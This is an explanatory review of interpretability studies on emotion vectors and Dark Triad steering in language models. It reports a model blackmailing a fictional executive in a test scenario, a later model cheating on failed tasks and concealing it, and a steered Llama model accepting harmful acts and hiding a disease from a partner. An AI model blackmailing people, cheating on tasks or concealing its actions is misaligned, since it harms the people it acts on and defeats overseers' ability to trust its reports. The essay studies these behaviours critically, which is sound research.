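A language model's emotion vectors respond to all the characters in the text it processes or produces, whereas a person's feeling of desperation is clearly their own. In the blackmail scenario, the "desperate" vector became active as the model processed Kyle's plea for secrecy, and again as it planned Alex's response. Sofroniew and colleagues call the vectors "local" because they represent whichever emotion is most relevant to the text at that point. In Anthropic's example, the vectors temporarily represent a character's emotions while Claude writes a story.

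The researchers looked for a representation of emotion specific to the assistant. In dialogues between a person and an AI, they found one set of directions for the current speaker's emotions and another, nearly unrelated set for the other party's emotions. But the same directions applied whether the speaker was the person or the AI, and they were much the same when the speakers were labeled "Person 1" and "Person 2".

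They also looked for a lasting emotional state by training a classifier on dialogues in which a character's emotion was hidden or had nothing to do with the conversation. The classifier identified the right emotion out of 15 in 39 to 83 percent of cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7 percent for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most contained little emotion. The researchers suspected it had learned quirks of the training dialogues, though they could not rule out a lasting state in a form their methods missed. The model might also have no such state, since it can look back at earlier text when an emotion becomes relevant again.

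If the unsteered model blackmails Kyle out of something like desperation, the motive could belong to the network, to the assistant Anthropic trained it to play, or to Alex, the role the assistant has taken on for the test. When an actor playing Macbeth stabs Duncan, the ambition is Macbeth's, and the actor may only want to perform well. The comparison is imperfect because the actor's knife is a prop, while a model with a real email account could send a real threat. For this reason, Sofroniew and colleagues argue against dismissing the vectors as "just" character simulation. Their argument is a good reason to take the vectors seriously when predicting what a model will do, but it does not show that the network has a goal of its own that lasts from one role to the next.

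Because the vectors are local, the steering results are also harder to interpret. The researchers steered throughout the blackmail evaluation, which may have changed how the model interpreted Kyle's emails as well as how it represented Alex. In one steered run, the model wrote that threatening Kyle would work well because he was "desperate to hide this". Steering may have increased blackmail partly by making Kyle seem easier to blackmail. Researchers could check this by steering only while the model processes Kyle's emails in some runs, and only while it writes Alex's reasoning in others.

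### Emotions, concepts or situations

Sofroniew and colleagues describe their findings as "functional emotions", meaning emotion-like behavior that comes from internal representations of emotion concepts. They make no claim about feelings. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) object to this description. They argue that emotions serve two functions, interpreting a situation and reorganizing how a person deals with it. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act. Goldenberg and Gross think the vectors partly perform the first function but see no evidence of the second.

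They also point out that brain-imaging studies have not found a consistent pattern of activity for each human emotion, so to them a single stable vector for fear looks more like knowledge of the concept than the emotion itself. This assumes that an emotion would vary in a network as it does in a brain, which need not be true. Their point about reorganization is stronger. They write that the structure of the model's computation is fixed. But what a language model attends to depends on its internal activity, so adding the "afraid" vector might narrow its attention to signs of danger, which researchers could test.

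Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, reaches a similar conclusion using four standards that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed for representations of belief. She sees strong evidence that the model uses the vectors, but only in the weak sense that changing them changes its behavior. There is less evidence that they are coherent or work the same way across topics. The standard of accuracy has no direct counterpart for emotions, because an emotion can be appropriate or inappropriate but not true or false.

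The cosmologist Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, proposes a rival explanation of the steering results. The model may represent features of its situation, such as how few options remain or whether anyone is watching. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector built from stories about desperation would also partly capture "an agent running out of options". On this account, the label "desperate" only roughly describes what the vector represents, and adding the vector makes the model continue as though it were running out of options.

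Peiris draws on Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model's "desperate" activity rose during failed attempts at a task and fell once it found a way forward, even if that meant cheating. But in other tests, vectors for pleasant emotions increased destructive actions, and vectors for unpleasant ones reduced them. When the model worked on an impossible proof, its "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors became more active as it presented a wrong answer.

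Some of this fits either account, because people can also feel satisfied with a wrong answer, and different emotions can lead people to misbehave in different ways. Peiris also argues that if desperation were driving the cheating, the steered model should have sounded desperate. This argument is weak, because a desperate person can sound composed.

Peiris's suggested tests are more valuable. Anthropic found features related to concealment and avoiding suspicion in episodes where the model hid what it had done, but did not report how active the emotion vectors were in those episodes. If the emotion vectors barely changed while the concealment features were strongly active, they would fail to capture something important about that kind of misconduct. In the failed tasks, researchers could check whether features related to cheating became active before the "desperate" vector did. If so, the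 cheating probably did not begin with desperation.

Other researchers have repeated parts of the method on different models. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that in a small model with 24 layers, vectors for 20 emotions were easiest to tell apart halfway through the model and almost identical near the beginning and at the end. In *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026), stronger steering made the emotion in the text more pronounced in three models from the Qwen and Llama families. These results suggest that emotion directions are common in language models. They do not replicate the findings on cheating and blackmail, because a model can sound angrier without behaving worse.

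### Steering toward the Dark Triad

Psychologists use the term "Dark Triad" for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, three personality traits that all involve callousness. In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) tried to produce these traits in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Outside researchers can examine and change this model's internal activity.

Berg and Lulla used a sparse autoencoder to look for suitable features. The model responded to 140 items from personality questionnaires, once under instructions to be manipulative and entitled and once under instructions to be kind and honest. They picked the three features that most strongly distinguished the manipulative responses, which were labeled "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences". For comparison, they chose three other features by searching the labels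 for words such as "narcissistic".

They tested the model in five ways:

- A 27-item Dark Triad questionnaire asked it to describe itself.
- A 36-item empathy questionnaire covered both recognizing and sharing other people's feelings.
- Twelve everyday scenarios, which the researchers wrote themselves, asked about choices such as taking credit for a team's work.
- Twenty moral dilemmas asked whether it would accept a harmful act. In half of them the harm brought little benefit, and in the other half it brought a large one.
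- In six rounds of a game, it advised another player which of two options was better, and could gain by lying.

Each score below is an average of five runs. Scores are on a scale from 1 to 5, and percentages are the share of harmful acts the model accepted.

| Measure | No steering | Three main features increased | Same features decreased | Features chosen by label | Told to be Machiavellian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
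| Dark Triad questionnaire | 2.56 | 3.31 | 2.51 | 2.96 | 4.66 |
| Selfish choices in everyday scenarios | 1.38 | 2.15 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 4.83 |
| Callousness | 1.77 | 3.73 | 2.10 | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| Recognizing others' emotions | 3.92 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 3.80 | 4.27 |
| Harm for little benefit | 20% | 48% | 40% | 46% | 40% |
| Harm for a large benefit | 20% | 50% | 36% | 56% | 50% |

Increasing the main features made the model describe itself as much more callous but only slightly worse at recognizing emotions. Berg and Lulla compare this to people with Dark Triad traits, who tend to understand others' feelings without sharing them. In the everyday scenarios, the model became more willing to report a colleague's mistake for its own advantage, claim credit for a team's work and retaliate against an insult.

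The average score for everyday choices rose by 0.77 points on a five-point scale, which the paper reports as 10.62 standard deviations. The figure is so high because the standard deviation here measures variation in the same model's score between repeated runs, which was very small. Studies of people use the variation between individuals, so their figures are not comparable with this one.

In the everyday scenarios, the model read that it was taking a personality questionnaire and then chose a number from 1 to 5. Berg and Lulla treat these answers as a measure of behavior, although the model did not carry out any of the acts described, such as taking credit from someone. The features chosen by label left these answers unchanged but more than doubled the share of harmful acts the model accepted in the dilemmas. This conflicts with Berg and Lulla's conclusion that those features changed only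 how the model described itself.

### Exploitation without deception

The paper claims that steering made the model more exploitative but did not affect deception. The evidence comes from the advice game and two of the everyday scenarios.

The game is poor evidence of whether the model was willing to lie, because the model may have been ignoring the payoffs. Its answers were the same in every condition, even when the researchers told it to be Machiavellian, an instruction that pushed several other scores close to their maximum. When they swapped the payoffs of the two options, the model still recommended option B. Berg and Lulla themselves describe this as a default preference for B.

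The two scenarios are more informative. One was about letting a colleague take the blame for something, and the other about hiding a car's defect from a buyer. The model gave both the lowest possible score with and without steering, although steering changed several other answers. Both questions were able to detect a change. Under the Machiavellian instruction, the average for all 12 scenarios was 4.83 out of 5, which is possible only if both of these scores rose to at least 3.

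However, steering made the model willing to hide a sexually transmitted disease from a partner, which is plainly deceptive, and more willing to let a misunderstanding continue when the model stood to benefit. The features may therefore have little effect on some kinds of deception and a larger effect on others.

A dissociation occurs when an intervention changes one behavior but not another. It is evidence that the two do not depend on exactly the same process. But a single dissociation can also arise because one behavior is harder to change. A weak painkiller may relieve a headache and do nothing for a broken leg, even though a larger dose would help with both. To rule this out, researchers look for a double dissociation, in which another intervention changes the second behavior but not the first. Here that would mean finding a feature that made the model lie more without making it more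 exploitative.

Berg and Lulla also amplified each of the three main features separately. Amplifying "manipulation and control" increased exploitation without affecting aggression, while amplifying "acting without consequences" made the model more aggressive and more willing to ignore bullying. This suggests that the Dark Triad has separable parts inside the model. However, the differences were often small and were based on a few questions.

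In the everyday scenarios, combining the three features produced an increase of 0.77, less than the 0.85 total of their separate increases (0.19, 0.34 and 0.32). These figures do not support the paper's claim that the features had more effect together than the sum of their separate effects. However, a few selfish answers appeared only when the researchers combined the features.

Berg and Lulla suggest that safety training may have protected the model against deception more than against exploitation. They could test this by steering a version of the model from before that training. They repeated their main comparisons with less randomness in the model's answers and got similar results. However, they studied only one model, so the pattern may not hold for others.

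### A trait that appears on demand

The steered model's answers do not show that the ordinary model has a hidden callous trait. The simplest reason is that a short instruction to be Machiavellian produced far more selfish answers than steering did (last column of the table), and this shows that the model can play such a character, not that it was Machiavellian all along. Berg and Lulla found their features by asking for this kind of role-play, so steering may partly reproduce the role without the instruction.

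Human psychopathy is diagnosed from how someone has behaved over many years, whereas the steered model's traits last only as long as the steering. A person who gave callous answers while on a drug, and kind ones before and after, would not meet the definition.

To learn whether these features influence the ordinary model, researchers would need to find selfish or harmful answers it gives without steering, then check whether the features are active and whether removing them changes the answers. The experiment includes a rough version of this test. The unsteered model accepted harm in 20 percent of the dilemmas. If the three features were responsible, decreasing them should have lowered that share, but it rose to 40 percent when the harm brought little benefit and 36 percent when it brought a lot. This result is not decisive, because the decrease may have pushed the model into a state that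 never normally occurs. Steering at full strength made harm more acceptable to the model, whichever features the researchers changed and in whichever direction. Amplifying random features, which Berg and Lulla did not try, would show whether almost any disturbance has this effect.
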